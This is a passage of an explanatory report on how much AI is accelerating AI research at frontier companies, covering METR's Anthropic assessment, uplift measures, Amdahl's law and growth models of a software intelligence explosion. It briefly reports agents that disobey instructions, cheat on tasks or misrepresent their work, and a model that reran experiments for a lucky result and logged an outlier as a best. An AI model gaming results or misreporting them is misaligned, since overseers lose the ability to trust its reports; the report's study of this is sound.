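The test is better suited to comparing models with each other, and on that measure they are clearly improving. But the decisions it tests are also fairly small. Anthropic compares Claude's progress to an employee's career. The employee starts by carrying out tasks that others have specified, later receives a goal and works out the method, and at the most senior level decides which problems are worth working on. Choosing the next step in an investigation belongs to the middle stage. Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals.

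OpenAI's data on what agents do is consistent with this. By August 2026, researchers were using agents more in every phase of the work, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the text agents produced. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because planning takes few words compared with writing code, even when a person does it.

### Work that AI finishes on its own

An AI system can contribute to nearly every task while completing few of them alone. In September 2026, Favaro and Wright published Anthropic's measurements of the share of research and development work that AI completes autonomously, with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

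The gap between 26% of the work and more than 80% of the code makes sense if people still guide and correct most projects in which Claude writes the code. The increase within five months is remarkable, though it may partly reflect people trusting the agents more, as well as the agents getting better. The 26% figure also does not mean that AI is responsible for a quarter of Anthropic's progress, because the work that AI can finish alone is probably easier than average, and a single good decision about a training run can matter more than hundreds of completed tasks.

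OpenAI instead measures agent labour in agent-workdays, each of which is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent produces. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. This measure can overstate how much agents contribute, since a researcher who leaves four agents running for eight hours adds four agent-workdays even if three of the agents fail. It can also understate their contribution, because an agent that succeeds will often do more in an hour than a person would.

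Agent use is also very uneven. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher by agent use spent more than $600 a day on running models, and the researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort real tasks by how long a person would need and to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 across several task lengths. But over the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If those tend to be the vaguer tasks, the true success rates are lower.

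OpenAI has nevertheless concluded that it now has an automated "research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Because the definition includes human direction, the claim is consistent with frequent interventions. A system that needs help during a day-long task can still save a lot of time.

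### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Figures about code and tasks show that AI does a lot of the work, but they don't measure how much sooner better models arrive as a result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's own data to examine whether the capabilities of the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

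According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October 2026, doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. They interviewed about 15 employees. METR's list of the internal data, as quoted by Mowshowitz, included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, benchmark scores of internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds it up, and forecasts for a future model.

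This was much more access than outsiders usually get, but METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic could also remove non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the aim was to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

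METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

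Other reasonable analyses of the index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the estimate drops to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would weaken the headline result, but the published data aren't enough to determine which is right.

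In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's warning that the acceleration shown by the index may be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Messier work may be improving more slowly. METR's team disagreed on some points, but most of those who worked on the assessment judged that the pace had about doubled.

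METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, this guess, taken literally, means that AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would then be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would be making its progress about 1.6 times as fast. This ratio, the progress multiplier, is lower than 1.9 because not all of the acceleration comes from AI. The calculation ignores that AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period, which would raise the multiplier.

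The 80% estimate deserves less weight than the estimate of the pace. Anyone can argue about the index, but Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Outside readers have to rely on METR's judgment, which METR describes as substantially uncertain.

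Anthropic's public account was more cautious. The company stated in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public statement was therefore literally correct, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close to 2 the estimate was. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

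The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

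### What still depends on people

In all the tests where AI outperformed skilled researchers, people had chosen the problem and defined success. Anthropic's staff wrote the training script and its correctness checks, and they picked the weak-to-strong problem because it had a clear score. In most research at a frontier company, nobody can define such a score in advance. For example, a better benchmark result may come from a flaw in the benchmark. People still have to decide which measurements to trust before they commit months of compute to a training run.

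They also have to check the agents. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. A company that lets agents run most of its experiments therefore needs a way to tell real improvements from false reports of them, and it can only partly rely on other AI systems with similar faults to do this.

METR believed in October that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Doing so would meet a higher standard than finishing a quarter of the work with light supervision. But Anthropic's researchers told METR about significant "signs of life", which suggested that AI might soon meet that standard.

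## Why faster research work need not mean equally faster progress

Engineers at Anthropic merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024, but the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures can be right because the amount of code merged doesn't measure how much that code improves the models.

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in one hour that would have taken a researcher ten, a tenfold speedup on that task. Fixing bugs is only part of a researcher's week, so the productivity uplift, which compares everything the researcher produces with and without AI, might be 3. The progress multiplier, which measures how much faster the company's models improve, might be only 1.5, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and some of the improvement comes from larger training runs, which faster debugging doesn't provide. Someone who describes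 AI research as "ten times faster" could mean any of these three measures, and the consequences would be very different.

### Amdahl's law

When only part of a process speeds up, the rest limits the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. To derive it, take a project that used to last one unit of time. AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, so that share now takes p/s. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole:

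speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 80% of a 100-hour project ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours, about 3.6 times faster overall.

Making the AI even faster helps only a little. If it did its share 100 times faster instead of 10, the project would take 20.8 hours, a speed-up of 4.8. If it did its share instantly, the speed-up would be 5. The gain would be larger if the AI stayed at its original tenfold speed but also took on half of the remaining 20 hours of work. The project would then take 19 hours, a speed-up of 5.3.

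The tasks that AI can't do took up a fifth of the original project, but they take up 71% of the 28-hour version. Hard-to-automate tasks can therefore come to fill most of a researcher's week even if they take no longer than before. For the same reason, automating a large share of the work doesn't guarantee a large speed-up. At Anthropic, AI finishes 26% of research and development work alone. If it did that work instantly and helped with nothing else, research and development there would go only 1.35 times faster.

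The system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists weaknesses reported by Anthropic's staff that make some research work hard to automate. They include managing vague, week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste and checking results. In one case, the model had finished speeding up some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one outlier as a new best. A person has to catch that kind of mistake, and running the experiments faster doesn't speed up that check.

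Anthropic also sees Amdahl's law in its code review, which has become a bottleneck. Suppose a code change used to take five hours to write and one hour to review, and Claude cuts the writing to half an hour. The total falls from six hours to an hour and a half, so the change goes through four times as fast, but review now takes two thirds of the time instead of a sixth. Merging ten times as many changes would still require ten times as many hours of review. Similarly, Anthropic's employees now come up with far more ideas for projects, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

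However, bottlenecks can shift. Reviewing is the slow part, and Claude now speeds it up by doing some of it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is compatible with Amdahl's law, because slow tasks set a fixed limit only if AI never gets better at them.

### What an uplift figure measures

Amdahl's law also assumes that people go on doing the same work. In practice, they do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, which makes "how much more productive are you?" an ambiguous question. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) describes an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't help with documents. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33.

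But the engineer still works eight hours. If half the day still goes to each kind of work, the engineer now produces four documents and eight code changes. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the uplift measured on the new tasks is 1.5. The gain in value lies between this figure and the uplift measured on the original tasks, because the extra code changes are worth something but the engineer didn't think them worth the time before.

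The gap between these measures of uplift widens as AI gets better. In METR's example, a code change that used to take five hours now takes one. The uplift is 1.67 on the tasks people did before AI, 3 on the tasks they do with it, and 2.24 in the value of their work. This ordering, with value in the middle, depends on people knowing how much AI helps them and using their time well, which they often don't.

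METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. METR researcher Kwa (2026) gives examples from colleagues, such as redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. AI can speed up such a task enormously while hardly benefiting the project.

Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. AI judges estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to write each merged change without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained more than 24 hours' worth of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody could have written that much by hand in a day, so AI was clearly helping. But without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else, so Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

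Kwa tries to work out how much of Anthropic's eightfold rise in code is real productivity uplift. In the simplest version, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their output is

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With eight times as much code and no change in the other work, research output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. In this formula, extra code can make up for some of the other work. Under Amdahl's law, code is useful only in fixed proportion to the other work. If that were true and coding was half of the job, even infinitely fast coding would at most double the amount of code, because researchers would have no use for more. They actually produced eight times as much, so the proportion can't be fixed unless most of the new code is close to useless.

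Kwa varied how easily code can substitute for other work, and over a wide range the uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. If AI helps less with high-stakes code than with routine code, the uplift is 2.3 to 2.7. The larger worry is that AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the uncertainty was large. Correcting for that would lower the uplift to about 2.

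Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. This could be too low because it counts only AI's help with coding, and others at METR disagree with its assumptions. It is still more useful than the eightfold rise in code, because it at least accounts for the parts of research other than coding.

### Polls and trials

The most direct way to measure uplift is to ask people. In March 2026, 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams answered a poll about Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much as they would without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have been working on anyway, which was meant to exclude Cadillac tasks. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the poll was informal and opt-in, and ran on Slack. Respondents chose from fixed options, and the question included an example uplift of 1.25, which may have influenced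 the answers. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than 4.

Self-reported productivity multipliers have risen fast. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a median of 2x for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By November, Cotra was citing informal reports from Anthropic staff of about 12x with the newest internal models.

Outside Anthropic, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately about the speed of their work and its value, meaning what they, their team or their managers would find valuable. The median reported change in value was a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect is this large.

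In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already criticised the company for relying on a survey of model use, which METR concluded gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 or weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

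The main reason to distrust self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), while the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Today's models are far stronger, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still relevant because the polls depend on the same kind of judgment.

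METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI (the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect, but the experiment probably missed the cases where AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

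Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to count the hours they spend on a task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably show by how much. The best-controlled estimates of the speedup are therefore old and probably too low, while current ones are mostly opinions, which probably overstate it.

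### How much uplift would double progress

Even with a perfect measurement of uplift, we would not know how much it speeds up progress. In April, Anthropic accepted that staff were reporting an uplift of about 4x with Mythos Preview, but estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Promising ideas still have to be tested at scale, which takes compute. The company has not published its calculation, but it estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40x.

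Ryan Greenblatt disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and puts the requirement at about 5. He begins with a stricter definition of uplift, called serial labour acceleration. This is the X at which a company would be just as productive as it is now if everyone there lost access to AI but could think, write, talk and do everything else X times faster. A fivefold acceleration is worth much more than having five times as many employees, because they would have to coordinate. It is also worth more than doing the current mix of tasks five times faster, because people do some of those tasks only because AI lets them do so with little effort.

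Greenblatt then assumes that research on algorithms depends on labour and experiment compute as follows:

research speed = labour acceleration^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, a labour acceleration of 4 makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to bigger training runs, which continue at their old pace. The progress multiplier is then two thirds of 2.15 plus one third, or about 1.75. For a progress multiplier of 2, research on algorithms has to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour acceleration of about 5.3.

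This result depends heavily on the exponent for labour, which nobody has measured well. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling progress would take a 3.7-fold acceleration at an exponent of 0.7 and a 21-fold acceleration at 0.3. A 40-fold requirement would imply an exponent of about 0.25, which is below that range.

Other estimates are much closer to Greenblatt's 5 than to Anthropic's 40. Greenblatt understands the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply about 8. Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponent but gets 3.5 for doubling the speed of research alone, without the contribution of bigger training runs. Cotra assumes that algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast and that labour and experiment compute matter equally. The second assumption makes the exponent one half, so the required uplift is the square of that speedup,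 between 4 and 9. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 for a company that has already been moving faster for several months, because it has used up the easier discoveries sooner.

Some of the dispute is probably about what counts as uplift. In April, Greenblatt guessed that the true labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55, far below the 4 in the poll. If poll results are inflated that much, a result of 40 might correspond to a real acceleration much closer to 5. Redwood Research does not dispute Anthropic's number if that is all it means, but asks the company to make this clear.

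The autumn figures allow a rough check. Staff were informally reporting an uplift of 12, and METR's estimates imply a progress multiplier of about 1.6 if one takes its guess about AI's contribution literally. Greenblatt's formula would turn a real acceleration of 12 into a multiplier of nearly 3, which is too high. It gives 1.6 for an acceleration of about 3.2, which would mean staff were overestimating by a factor of almost four. A reported uplift of 12 also gives about 1.6 if each doubling of reported uplift raises the multiplier by the same proportion and an uplift of 40 corresponds to a multiplier of 2, as Anthropic estimated.

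The inputs are so rough that the match could easily be a coincidence. But the match means that Anthropic's figure could be reasonable for poll answers and much too high for real labour acceleration. Anyone who took the figure as real acceleration in April would have thought the pace of progress was very far from doubling. By November, METR's staff mostly judged that the pace at Anthropic had already about doubled.

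### Has overall progress sped up?

Another approach is to ignore uplift and check whether capabilities are rising faster. METR's time horizons suggest that they are. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days. For models since 2023, METR originally estimated a doubling time of 165 days. That estimate fell to 131 days after METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, according to its comparison of the two versions. The trend since 2023 is faster than the long-run average in both versions, but how much faster depends partly on the choice of tasks.

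The choice of statistical method also matters more as models complete nearly all of the tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. Such an error makes the curve look steeper at the end.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a broader range of abilities. Its scores account for each benchmark's difficulty, judged by which models do well on it. Epoch AI took the best score at each point in time from December 2021 to December 2025 and compared the fit of a single straight line with that of two lines that meet at a break. The best fit had a break in April 2024, where the slope rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, a 1.85-fold increase (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). Two lines did better than one in 90% of resampled datasets on a standard test that penalises extra complexity, and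 in about 80% on a stricter test. Epoch AI did not test a smoothly accelerating curve, so the change may have been more gradual than a break suggests.

In April 2024, AI wrote almost none of the code at the leading companies, so AI research automation can't explain much of the near-doubling in the index's growth rate. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Human researchers had found a productive new way to train models, and a later acceleration of similar size could have the same kind of cause.

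That possibility came up again in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which scored clearly above the nearly straight line that Anthropic's version of the index had followed for years. Anthropic measured the change by dividing the slope after a chosen model by the slope before it. When the chosen model was Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. When it was Opus 4.6, one model later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28.

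Both calculations use the same scores. One gives a much higher figure because its later line covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a single unusual model determines the slope. The error bars for Mythos Preview are also large, since Anthropic has few benchmarks hard enough to test it well. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. Opus 4.7 belongs to a different tier of models, so this doesn't show that progress had slowed again, but it is a good reason not to assume a fourfold pace will continue.

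Several possible explanations for the jump don't involve AI doing research. Todd points out that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times as large. Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep repeating. The company may also have been catching up with its competitors, since outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public index, where Anthropic had been lagging. Todd's best guess is that the two indexes differ because Anthropic's gives more weight to coding and agent tasks. If so, the jump may have been real but limited to those skills, which are the ones most useful for AI research.

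Anthropic credited human research. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. This is the most direct evidence about the cause, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic keeps the details secret. Anthropic also investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

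Todd reaches a similar conclusion from the uplift figures. If AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's index showed roughly six months of progress in two months, which would require a far larger speedup.

Anthropic also made a weaker argument, that any AI contribution to Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so the jump couldn't show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up research. Greenblatt replies that if those weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause a larger one.

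The later data support the lower estimate of the jump. The 1.9-fold acceleration METR found in the autumn is close to the 1.86 from the earlier break and far from 4.28. If METR is right that growth in training compute doesn't explain this acceleration, a larger model can't fully explain it, even if model size accounts for much of the jump at Mythos Preview. Human researchers may have started the acceleration and AI may later have become its main cause, which would fit both Anthropic's account in April and METR's in November.

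## The conditions for progress that keeps accelerating

Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress and then got no better at research, the company would continue at twice its old speed without accelerating further. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI can produce it without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. A software-driven intelligence explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, because a company would have to make years of progress within months on roughly the chips it already has.

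The case for such an explosion has four premises:

1. AI systems can do all the work of AI research.
2. Better software provides proportionally more effective research labour, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers.
3. The extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. Nothing else that research needs, such as compute for experiments or data, runs short.

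If all four are true, AI researchers improve the software, the better software expands the research workforce, and the larger workforce makes the next improvement faster. The reasoning is valid, but some premises have much stronger evidence than others, and the argument may not require full automation.

### The growth model

Most analyses adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general:

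dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the effect of adding researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. Economists usually expect a lower value, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed number of researchers would improve the software by the same percentage every year. The higher β is, the faster that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

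Other fields, including computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, have needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. AI developers have also used up some easy, one-time gains. Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*: removing duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

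Better seeds don't produce more agricultural scientists, but better AI software can produce more AI researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good gives the company twice as much research labour from the same chips. Then E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the first equation, and writing c for k^λ, gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

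growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If they are equal, progress continues at a constant percentage rate. If λ is smaller, progress slows. The condition for acceleration is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

If a company has r = 1.5 and its AI researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), its software becomes about 2.8 times as efficient each time its cumulative research doubles. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last, but the company now has 2.8 times as many AI researchers, so it takes only 71% as long. If r were 0.7, the company would have only 1.6 times as many researchers to do twice as much research, and the next doubling would take 23% longer than the last.

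Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. This exponent is above 1 exactly when the ratio is, but the two can differ. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, for example, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.4.

### Research that AI has only partly automated

AI has not reached the starting point of this model. Anthropic thinks that delegating more and more development to AI could lead to full automation, given enough compute, but does not consider this inevitable. In August 2026, AI completed only about a quarter of the company's research and development work on its own. By Amdahl's law, the tasks left to people would eventually limit the speed of the whole process. But that limit loosens whenever AI takes over another task, and Tadepalli calculates how fast AI would have to take over tasks for progress to keep accelerating.

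In Tadepalli's model, better software helps research by increasing both capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improved, the company would have more AI labour but would still have to wait for people to do the tasks that AI can't. If only capability improved, it would have to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

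Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that has to exceed 1, and estimates the capability return at 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate is based mainly on METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the research work that still needs people. At those rates, software progress alone would shrink the human share of the work by more than two thirds a year.

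This apparently wide margin depends on METR's tasks being typical of AI research. Tadepalli took the spread of task lengths from 96 of these tasks, which are much better defined than setting research priorities. The model also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Anthropic has more suitable data, since Favaro and Wright sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each. They published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the individual ratings.

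The efficiency return is r itself, applied to the cost of running AI. It is only 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. That figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are rough and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. A more informative result is that the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

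### From better software to more researchers

The assumption that research labour grows in proportion to software quality is most convincing when AI improves by needing less compute to run. If a new model does the same work with half the compute, a company can run twice as many copies. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls about 3.2-fold a year, not counting better chips (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). At that rate, the same chips could run about ten times as many equally able AI researchers after two years.

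Existing estimates of r for AI research, however, mostly use training efficiency, which gives a company more capable models rather than more copies of the same model. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still grows in proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, yet Tadepalli points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that implication is wrong, a more capable model adds more research labour than the formula predicts, and extra copies of a weaker model add less.

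Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment from July 2026 that suggests extra AI labour can quickly lose its value. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Human contributors estimated that each 1% speedup cost about $2,500 of their labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where AI soon takes all the fruit it can reach. A better model could find improvements that these agents could not, so the experiment supports investing in capability over running more copies. However, the agents' results come from a single run on one task.

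Ord notes that a model in which A measures only efficiency describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would help more. This is reasonable only if a company can make good use of the extra copies.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate r from a period in which software improved at a steady rate while the research workforce grew. In such a period, the growth in labour just offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, and they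 put r between 1 and 4. Tadepalli's 1.07 comes from the same kind of comparison, with efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold.

Tadepalli also collects estimates from three other groups, Ho and Whitfill (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Erdil and colleagues (2024):

| Field | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
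| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below it. Ho and Whitfill also studied a third field, and their central values across all three run from about 1.2 to 1.9. Only the 90% interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant field, so the estimates slightly favour acceleration.

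These estimates of r also rely on a crude measure of research labour. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field. If they defined a field too narrowly, they missed contributors from neighbouring fields. Their estimate of r would then be wrong if the number of those contributors grew at a different rate. Most estimates of r also leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools around a model, so the true value could be higher.

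### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation if these estimates were right. Across Ho and Whitfill's three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine.

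They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the current doubling time of training efficiency from software alone. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. Together they take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 17 months begin only once AI does all the research. After nine doublings, the software would be 512 times as efficient on the same chips, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. If the doublings continued forever, each shorter than the last by the same ratio, they would all fit into just under 19 months, and efficiency would become infinite less than two months after the pace had risen tenfold. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so the model must stop being accurate before then, and it could do so long before the tenfold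 pace in month 17.

The value of λ is also suspicious. In the standard model, λ can't exceed 1 because it is meant to account for duplicated work. A value of 1.40 would mean that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Historical data constrain the ratio of λ to β better than either number alone, but the 17-month figure depends on the difference between them. With the same ratio and λ = 1, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends much more on whether r is above 1 than on this correction.

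The calculation also assumes that λ stays the same as the workforce grows. At full automation, according to Chan and colleagues, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* presents an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that research may be too hard to divide among so many workers. In the past, ways of dividing up research improved quickly enough that a shortage of researchers was usually the bigger problem, but that may change if the supply of labour suddenly grows much faster.

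A company could avoid some coordination problems by running its AI researchers faster instead of running more of them. But chips limit how fast any one copy can run, and some problems have to be solved in sequence. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested these growth models mostly at rates of a few percent a year. The models may therefore be poor guides to a workforce that doubles every few months.

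Acceleration can also begin and then stop. Burtsev treats the ideas available within one research approach as a finite stock. As developers use it up, further steps become so difficult that even strong feedback fades. A new architecture could extend the stock and restart the acceleration. Short bursts seem especially likely while AI is best at optimising code with a measurable target, because some of those gains are tightly limited. For example, if a calculation already runs at half the chips' theoretical maximum speed, better code can at most double its speed.

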